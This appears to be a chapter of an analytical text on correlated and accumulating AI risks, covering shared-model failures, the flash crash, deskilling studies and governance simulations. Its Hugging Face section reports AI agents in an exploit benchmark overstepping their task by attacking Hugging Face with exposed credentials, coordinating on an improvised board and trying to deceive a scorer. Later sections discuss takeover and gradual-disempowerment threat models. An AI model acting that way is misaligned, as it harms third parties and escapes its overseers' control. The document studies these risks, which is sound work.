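A common cause can make several systems fail together even if they are not connected. Suppose ten firms each rely on AI for an essential task, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. The firms may use ten unrelated models, or they may all use the same one and fail whenever it does.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
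| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Over a century, the firms have ten failures on average, whether they use independent models or share one. With independent models the failures are scattered over the years, while with a shared model all ten tend to happen in the same year. If the firms are hospitals that can cover for two closed neighbours but not three, the shared model is much more dangerous, though no hospital could tell this from its own records. The shared model also produces fewer years with any failure, so a regulator who waits for a first incident will probably wait longer and then face ten failures at once.

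The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is not realistic, because real firms share electricity, staff training and software. If a common cause had even a one-in-a-million chance of making them all fail, the true probability would be at least 100 trillion times higher. As with the filter and the reviewer, the risk depends on how many failures have a common source.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. Firms may face a milder version of this problem even if they buy their models from different suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they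 had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

Shared mistakes weaken the common safeguard of asking two models the same question and sending any disagreement to a person. When both models are wrong, this check would catch 67 per cent of cases if their mistakes were random, but only 40 per cent at the measured rate of matching wrong answers.

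Some of the similarity may come from the tests. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on an answer that counts as a mistake. For a model that misses 13 per cent of the questions, faulty questions could account for half its apparent mistakes. The correlation could therefore rise with accuracy even if models were not becoming more alike.

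Later work found that models also give similar answers to questions with no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Similar metaphors do no harm, and neither study measured how often AI products fail on the same day, which is the figure an analyst would need for the table. Firms would have to pool their incident records to produce it.

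### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules and had little in common with today's AI, but the crash is the best-documented case of automated systems amplifying one another's actions.

According to a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts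 but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The selling program treated this trading as a sign of a busy market and sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. The rule contains a feedback loop. If other traders resell each contract often enough to generate five trades, the program responds by selling another 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 contracts, a gain of 0.45. At 12 trades the gain is 1.08, and sales would keep accelerating until the program ran out of contracts.

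Overload and common cause also contributed. Falling futures prices pushed down share prices because traders bought futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price movement, so a large number of buyers withdrew at about the same time without copying one another. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier level, some at a penny a share. The futures began to recover after the exchange halted trading in them for five seconds.

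The trigger is still in dispute. The exchange objected that the investment firm's sales were a small part of the total. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. Albert Kyle and colleagues later found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Their programs seem to have kept working as usual after market conditions had made that behaviour harmful.

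Financial authorities worry that AI could make traders behave more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that three suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the outside AI models that British financial firms named. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data on how far firms depended on the same suppliers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called in January 2026 for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks. These assessments identify a plausible mechanism, but none documents a crash in which AI models failed together.

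In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated a classic study of herding with language models as the traders. The models relied more on their own information and followed other traders less than people had, which suggests that imitation may not be the main danger. But if many traders used the same model and gave it the same news, their trades could match without any of them imitating each other. The experiment did not test this, because each trader received its own private information.

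### Data centres that switched off together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, causing six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load then disconnected from the grid almost at once.

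The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) reported in a January 2025 incident review that the data centres' own protection systems had switched them to backup power and that the utilities had disconnected no one. Some of these systems transferred the load after three disturbances within a minute, and staff then had to reconnect it by hand. Each data centre would have done the same if it had been the only one on the line, so the simultaneous loss had a common cause and did not spread from one data centre to another.

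If many large loads disconnect at once, they could still start a cascade. When demand drops suddenly, generators produce more power than customers use, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In Virginia, the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to about 7 per cent above normal, which operators corrected. The effect would be larger on a smaller grid. The Texas grid operator, which has recorded smaller disconnections of the same kind, estimated that it could lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once before the frequency exceeded a safe limit of 60.4 hertz. NERC issued a formal alert about large loads in September 2025.

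The total size of the data centres on a grid is therefore a poor measure of this risk. Ten data centres of 300 megawatts each would exceed the Texas limit if they all disconnected after the third disturbance. If five of them were set to disconnect after the sixth instead, the same fault might remove only 1,500 megawatts. Grid planners need to know how each data centre's protection is set, which few had reason to ask about before the Virginia event.

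### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

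An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board on 8 July, asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day it obtained data from the company's servers, and another agent did the same and posted the details. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

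The figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how uniform the response was, because many of the 1,200 agents were not on the board at the time. METR identified 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined it.

The agents may have joined because others had, which would be contagion, or because similar agents in the same situation made the same choice, which would be a common cause. The timing fits both explanations, although it may at first suggest contagion. When a fire alarm rings, everyone in a building may leave within minutes without following anyone else. The post about Hugging Face could have had a similar effect, because it told hundreds of agents about the same opportunity at about the same time.

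The agents had much in common. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were also stuck on the same kind of problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

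Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. On 6 July, OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software hosting the board. By 8 July, new agents had started two more, and the agent that founded the main board did not know about the other. OpenAI thinks this tendency to communicate began with training in which agents were allowed to work together. On the main board, two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without contact.

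The agents even shared a mistake. Many had worked out the correct flag within a day, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer that would have accepted their answers. So many agents could make this mistake because they had read the same paper, and they spread it further by warning newcomers on the board about the supposed check.

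The reasons agents wrote down before joining the attack point mostly to a common cause. METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could receive more than one label.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
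| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them had a reason related to their own test, and only about a quarter mentioned an assignment. But an agent can be influenced by its peers without recording it, and agents may have learned from the board that Hugging Face was a promising place to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, produced the labels, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

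Other evidence shows that messages changed what agents did. One agent justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, to collect information for the others. One agent tried to postpone such an experiment. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it wrote that it would go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did. Messages could also restrain an agent. One agent that was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be deceptive.

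Comparing the two models gives a rough indication of how much the choice of model mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10 per cent) in METR's main collection from the board, but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. If the two figures describe comparable groups, its agents joined about half as often as the research model's. The groups may not be comparable, because the agents could have had different tasks or arrived at different times, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the 5 per cent as a share of activity, not of agents.

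Activity on the board fell sharply at the end of the attack, on 12 July, because a large fraction of the agents, including all 11 of the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. A common cause like this can easily be mistaken for group behaviour, in this case for the agents losing interest.

On balance, a common cause probably explains why so many agents were willing to attack, and communication explains why they attacked the same company on the same day. Communication also made the agents more capable, because they divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries. But METR studied only agents that had used the board, so it had no comparison group of isolated agents running the same model on the same impossible tasks.

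An experiment in a sealed test environment could separate the explanations. Researchers could post the same announcement to many groups of agents and vary whether other agents appeared to be joining. If each agent simply had a 90 per cent chance of responding to the announcement, then about 87 to 93 per cent would join in nearly every group of 533, whatever the others seemed to do. If agents imitated each other, participation would rise with the apparent number of attackers, and some groups might hardly react while nearly all agents joined in others. Nobody can currently run this test on the original research model, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers.

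## Delayed and accumulating harm

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage within days. Other harms from AI could build up over decades, for example if a profession loses the people who can do its work without AI. Analysts often model such harms with system dynamics, a method Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s.

### Stocks, flows and late corrections

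A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. Opening the tap further does not fill the bath at once, and the level may keep falling if the plug is out.

Suppose a profession has 100 members, loses 5 per cent of them a year and recruits five, so its size stays the same. Employers then hand junior work to AI and recruit only three people a year. If S is the number of members and t is the time in years,

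dS/dt = 3 − 0.05S

The solution is S(t) = 60 + 40e^(−0.05t). Membership falls to about 91 after five years, 84 after ten and 75 after twenty. It approaches 60, where the 5 per cent lost each year equals the three recruits who join.

The response is proportional, since a 40 per cent cut in recruitment eventually cuts membership by 40 per cent. But membership has fallen by only 9 per cent after five years, so anyone who judged the cut by its effects so far would underestimate its eventual effect more than fourfold.

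Restoring recruitment to five a year does not restore the profession at once.

| Years after recruitment returns to five | Members, if it returns in year 10 | Members, if it returns in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 75 |
| 5 | 88 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 85 |
| 20 | 94 | 91 |

In both cases the profession needs about 14 years to regain half of the members it lost. The old rate of recruitment is enough to bring the profession back, so this slow recovery isn't hysteresis.

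The equation assumes that a new recruit is as likely to leave as a veteran. If everyone instead works for exactly 20 years, membership falls by two a year and reaches 60 in year 20. If recruitment is restored in year 10, membership stays at 80 for a decade before rising, because the larger groups who joined before the cut are still retiring.

Training adds another delay, which can make a correction overshoot. Suppose training takes eight years and planners act when 84 members are left. Each year they admit five trainees plus a fifth of the shortfall from 100. None of these trainees qualifies for eight years, so the shortage gets worse and the planners admit more every year. By the time the first group qualifies, membership has dropped to 76 and the planners are admitting nearly ten trainees a year. Membership passes 100 about six years later and peaks at 122. The planners have cut admissions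 by then, but the cuts also take eight years to have an effect, and the profession ends up short of members again. The planners could avoid most of the overshoot by taking current trainees into account when setting admissions.

### Evidence on lost skill

Skill is also a stock, which practice fills and disuse drains. AI could stop beginners from acquiring skill or let experts lose it.

The best-known evidence about experts comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three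 months after it, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

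Poland also suspended its national screening programme during this period, on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, or had just changed their habits. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

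Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before, although chance could explain that fall. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unassisted groups had already lost some skill. But a change in patients or workload could also explain why detection fell both with and without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another criticism, that the study's secondary measures did not clearly fall. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, though the study was too small to rule out chance. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but the data were also compatible with a fall of nearly half.

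Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no skill loss in a study in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of patients in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but after they stopped using it, their adjusted results did not differ significantly from those before AI.

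The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. AI also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian data do not rule out a drop among the experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

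Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unassisted detection after doctors began to use AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but doctors' ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors' use of AI and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

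The evidence about beginners is stronger because researchers have run randomised experiments. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better at maths practice, but when the help was removed they did worse than students who had never had it. A version that guided students step by step largely removed the harm. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. Karny and colleagues, however, detected no later loss of skill in their experiment.

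*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found, in experiments with 1,222 people, that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help was enough to make people perform worse and give up more often once they had to work without it. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so this probably reflects effort more than skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), how much people kept reasoning for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help.

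Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the result "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less time practising tasks that a tool does reliably and more on other tasks. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, and recommended regular practice without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

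Suppose AI raises detection by 8 points when doctors use it, which is the average in a set of trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, and lost skill lowers detection by 6 points when they don't. Average detection then improves if doctors use AI in more than 43 per cent of procedures. A hospital that used AI almost always would gain nearly the full 8 points, but its doctors would detect less than they did before AI whenever the system failed.

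### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh extends the idea of accumulation from single skills to civilisation. She contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, while under the accumulative hypothesis, society weakens slowly until it collapses.

| Step | Decisive | Accumulative |
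|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: what starts it | One superintelligent AI with harmful goals | Many AI systems, each causing local harm |
| Propagation: how it spreads | Quickly, through nearly every important system | Along particular routes between groups of systems |
| Amplification: what makes it grow | Each resource the AI gains helps it gain more | Harms worsen one another and weaken society's ability to correct them |
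| Transition: how it ends | The AI escapes all control | A trigger brings down weakened institutions |

Both routes contain reinforcing loops, so the main differences are the number of sources and the time over which the damage builds up.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

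An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and riots follow. People who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, while errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

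### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, those institutions could keep running while serving people's interests less and less.

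The process could reinforce itself. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on taxing its citizens, as some oil-rich states do, and so has less reason to please voters. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people. No AI has to seize power for this to happen, and each decision to replace a person may be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making each AI system do what its developer intends would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

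In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar mechanism, which he called a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out, because others take over from any that drop out. In one of his scenarios, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. They increasingly trade with one another instead of serving people, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

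Replacing one decision-maker may achieve little when companies must follow whichever competitor automates first. Suppose each of ten competing companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing to hand its management to AI, and the others must follow once one does. The chance that the whole industry automates is then 65 per cent. If a new director at one company refuses to automate unless a competitor does so first, the chance falls only to 61 per cent. A rule that halved every company's chance would lower the industry's to 40 per cent.

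### Objections to the slow scenarios

These arguments include many feedback loops but no estimates of their strength, and accumulation alone does not lead to collapse. Suppose AI does 2 units of damage to institutions each year, and society repairs a tenth of all outstanding damage. The damage levels off at 20 units. For it to keep growing, something must limit repair. If society can never repair more than 2.5 units a year, damage still levels off when AI adds 2.4 units a year, but keeps growing when AI adds 2.6. After 30 years the two cases would still look similar, with about 23 and 25 units of damage, so an observer would need good estimates of both the damage and repair rates to tell them apart.

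Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulation. This is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't make collapse more likely. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how the loops interact or which signals would warn of a collapse.

Societies also adapt. A shortage of experts raises their pay, which attracts recruits, and a hospital that notices fading skills can schedule practice without AI. Kasirzadeh discusses the related objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction. She replies that today's world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since the world economy shrank in 2020 and more than recovered the next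 year.

Kulveit and colleagues give a better reply, which is that people usually force institutions to adapt by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere, and these powers would weaken if institutions no longer needed people. Adaptation is therefore least reliable in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Critics can answer that people would still own the AI companies and could ask AI for advice on protecting their interests. The disagreement is largely about whether ownership and legal rights would still protect people once human labour had no economic value, and there is little evidence on that yet.

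The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed. The erosion may have made the attack possible and recovery harder, but her hypothesis is that a modest shock would be enough. A clearer test would apply the same modest shock to a weakened society and a healthy one.

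### A simulation of an AI pause

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues (June 2026), simulates how harm from AI might lead governments to restrict its development. In the model, AI progress speeds up further progress and helps safety research. Harm angers the public, which leads to regulation that slows progress. Activists strengthen that response, while companies with money at stake obstruct it. Anyone building such a simulation has to specify the strength of each feedback loop.

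| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which causes affect which | The team's own accounts, which it checked against published research |
| Units | The team's choice of a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI with fully general abilities |
| Strength of each effect | The team's judgement, which users can replace with their own |
| Check on the results | Whether they look plausible to the team |

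The curves thus show what follows from the team's beliefs and are not forecasts fitted to data. WillPetillo and colleagues value the model mainly because building it exposed assumptions they had not noticed. They have not yet systematically tested how much the results change when the numbers change. They also represent harmful incidents as a smooth rate, although real incidents are sudden events that make headlines, so the model cannot show what a single triggering event would do.

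Their most general result comes from a smaller model of a growing capacity and a limit that lags behind it. In one simple version, capacity grows at a yearly rate of *a* times the gap between the two, and the limit rises at *c* times the gap. The gap then changes at the rate (*a* − *c*) × gap, so it closes only if *c* is greater than *a*. With a gap of 10 units and *a* at 0.5, capacity grows by another 10 units before it stops if *c* is 1, and by another 50 if *c* is 0.6. If *c* is also 0.5, capacity grows by 5 units a year forever, and if *c* is lower, it grows exponentially.

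This version assumes that regulators respond immediately. If they respond to an earlier value of the gap, even c = 1, twice the minimum, fails once the delay exceeds about 15 months. The correction then overshoots, as it did with the trainees, and each swing is larger than the last. The team identifies faster responses to incidents as one of the most valuable improvements, and this calculation supports that advice. The figure of 15 months, however, depends on invented values of a and c.

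Another simulation, *Dynamical models of AI governability* by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, makes more use of data. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work, and simulates which of the two comes to dominate. The researchers based the speed of turnover on how often companies release major models, but relied on judgement for other important inputs, such as the assumption that both kinds of work are equally good at reproducing themselves. To reflect this uncertainty, they ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges.

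With their central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25 per cent of the total. Halving the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI lowers this to just below 10 per cent, their somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk. They also found support in Anthropic's published reports for one of their predictions, that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same model. This suggests that audits miss some misbehaviour, but it doesn't test the long-run figure of 25 per cent. In the simulations, every safe path closely matched an unsafe one in the amount of misbehaviour observed.

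## Estimating nonlinear models and testing their forecasts

The simulations of AI governance in the previous section depend on their builders' judgement about how strong each feedback loop is. A loop's strength is harder to estimate from data than that of a one-way causal chain, because every variable in a loop is both a cause and an effect of the others.

### Why correlation cannot separate the two halves of a loop

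Suppose people who rely on AI for a task lose some skill at it, and people with less skill rely on AI more. A researcher surveys workers once and finds that heavy users tend to be less skilled. The table shows three sets of causes that would produce this same correlation if the other influences on use and on skill were unrelated and varied by one unit on average.

| Effect of one more unit of AI use on skill | Effect of one more unit of skill on AI use | Correlation |
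|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | None | −0.45 |
| None | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.45 |

Limiting AI use would protect people's skill if the top row is true, but not if the middle row is. A larger survey would measure the correlation more precisely, but it would not show which row is true.

A balancing loop can hide the effects that two variables have on each other. If AI incidents lead companies to spend more on safety, and the spending prevents incidents equally strongly, the correlation between the two is zero, and a researcher might conclude that safety spending is useless. Records from a house with a good thermostat would be just as misleading, because the boiler burns far more fuel on cold days while the indoor temperature hardly changes.

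The usual tools for causal analysis, like Bayesian networks, exclude cycles. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and random outside influences. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that such a model without cycles always has exactly one solution, so it gives every outcome a definite probability.

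### Three ways to estimate a loop

One remedy is to unroll the loop over time. The analyst draws AI use in January, skill in February, use in March and so on as separate variables, so that no arrow points backwards and ordinary methods apply. This works only if the time between measurements is shorter than one pass around the loop. If a loop has a gain of 0.5 and each pass takes a week, an initial change almost doubles within three months. Quarterly data would show the almost doubled effect all at once, so cause and effect would again look simultaneous.

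Unrolling also assumes that no outside influence affects both variables. A new version of a chatbot, for example, might attract more users and also change the work employers use to judge skill. The analyst could then mistake the resulting correlation for an effect of use on skill.

Bongers and colleagues keep the loop and work out the mathematics of models with cycles. The equations in such models may have no solution, or several. Suppose AI company A's spending on chips equals company B's spending plus $10 million, minus a levy equal to half of A's spending. Company B matches A's spending. The only solution is that each company spends $20 million and A pays a levy of $10 million. If the government abolishes the levy, no solution exists, because A cannot spend $10 million more than a company that always matches it. In reality, spending would keep rising until something else stopped it, so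 the model could not describe where the system comes to rest, which is what analysts often use cyclic models for.

A system with a tipping point has the opposite problem, because its equations can have several solutions at once.

The same paper shows that if a group of variables containing a loop settles on exactly one output for every input, an analyst can replace the group with a single box and still correctly predict the effects of interventions elsewhere. In the earlier example of the bank, each extra point in the underlying default rate led to two points of actual defaults. A chain model with one arrow of strength two would correctly predict the effect of a recession, but not the effect of a law that stopped the bank from basing interest rates on its forecasts, because that law would change what happens inside the box.

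A researcher can break the loop by choosing at random who may use AI. Skill then no longer affects use, so any later difference in skill between the groups shows the effect of AI. For the three rows of the table, this experiment would give −0.5, zero and −0.24. To find the loop gain, the researcher would also have to train a randomly chosen group and record how much AI they then used. The gain is the product of the two effects. In the bottom row it is only about 0.06, so an analyst could ignore the loop there even though both effects are real.

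Such experiments assume that the participants don't affect one another. That is reasonable for Glickman and Sharot's laboratory tests of AI bias, but not for a loop that runs through a whole society. People who never use a chatbot still read what its users write, so both groups change and the comparison may understate the effect. Researchers can randomise entire companies or towns, but this is expensive and gives them few cases to compare. They can also use accidental experiments, such as Italy's block on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in 2023. Comparing Italy with its neighbours could reveal short-term effects if few Italians bypassed the block, but four weeks is too short to study the slow harms described in the previous section.

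### Growth curves that look alike at first

Even an accurate estimate of today's loop gain doesn't show where growth will stop. The simplest equation for growth with a limit is the logistic equation:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

Here y is the quantity that grows, k is its initial growth rate and L is its ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves. All three start at 1 and have the same k.

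| Pure exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.99 | 9.91 |
| 50 | 49.8 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 990 |

When the exponential reaches 50, the curve with the lower ceiling is less than 5 per cent below it. The two are even harder to tell apart if the analyst must also estimate k, because an exponential with a growth rate 1.2 per cent lower than k stays within 2 per cent of that logistic curve up to the same point. Afterwards the gap grows without limit.

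Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that this problem affects S-shaped curves in general. Early data constrain the growth rate well but the ceiling very poorly, and the reverse is true of late data. In one family of curves, growth is exactly exponential until the curve reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

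The early data may also come from unusual cases. The first people to adopt a technology are often enthusiasts, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to everyone else's. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity or incubation period. Case numbers in the two epidemics were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

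Analysts who fit S-curves too early tend to mistakenly place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasters also announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. A study published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

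The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research group, had a similar experience. According to *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, an early IHME model fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths and took many of its settings from the outbreak in China. In early April 2020 the group forecast about 60,000 American deaths by August, but the actual number was over 150,000.

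Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows mainly at the beginning. They also recommend using knowledge from outside the data. In 500 simulations with a true ceiling of 1, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy early measurements. The estimates averaged 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. These averages probably overstate the benefit of knowing the growth rate. They had started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range that already averages 1, and the individual estimates were slightly more scattered when they knew the growth rate.

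The size of the population limits how far an epidemic can spread, but AI has fewer limits of this kind. Chip factory capacity limits the supply of computing power for a few years, but nobody knows how far better algorithms could take AI. The maximum benchmark score of 100 per cent is not a limit on how capable AI can become. The lack of a clear upper limit is one reason the disputes over AI progress described earlier are so hard to settle.

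### Testing forecasts of rare events

Waiting to see which model is right is a weak test when the outcome is rare. Suppose one model gives an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 90 per cent under the first model and 99 per cent under the second. After such a decade, someone who had considered the models equally likely should favour the second by only 52 to 48.

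Ziosi and colleagues point out that some AI risks, including loss of control, have no relevant historical data. They say analysts may need to rely on structured expert judgement instead, although researchers have done little work on how to use it for advanced AI or where it fails. Smaller incidents happen more often, so they are better tests of a model's forecasts, provided the model predicts them too. If it doesn't, the best available evidence is how similar methods have performed in other fields.

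### Simple rules against expert judgement

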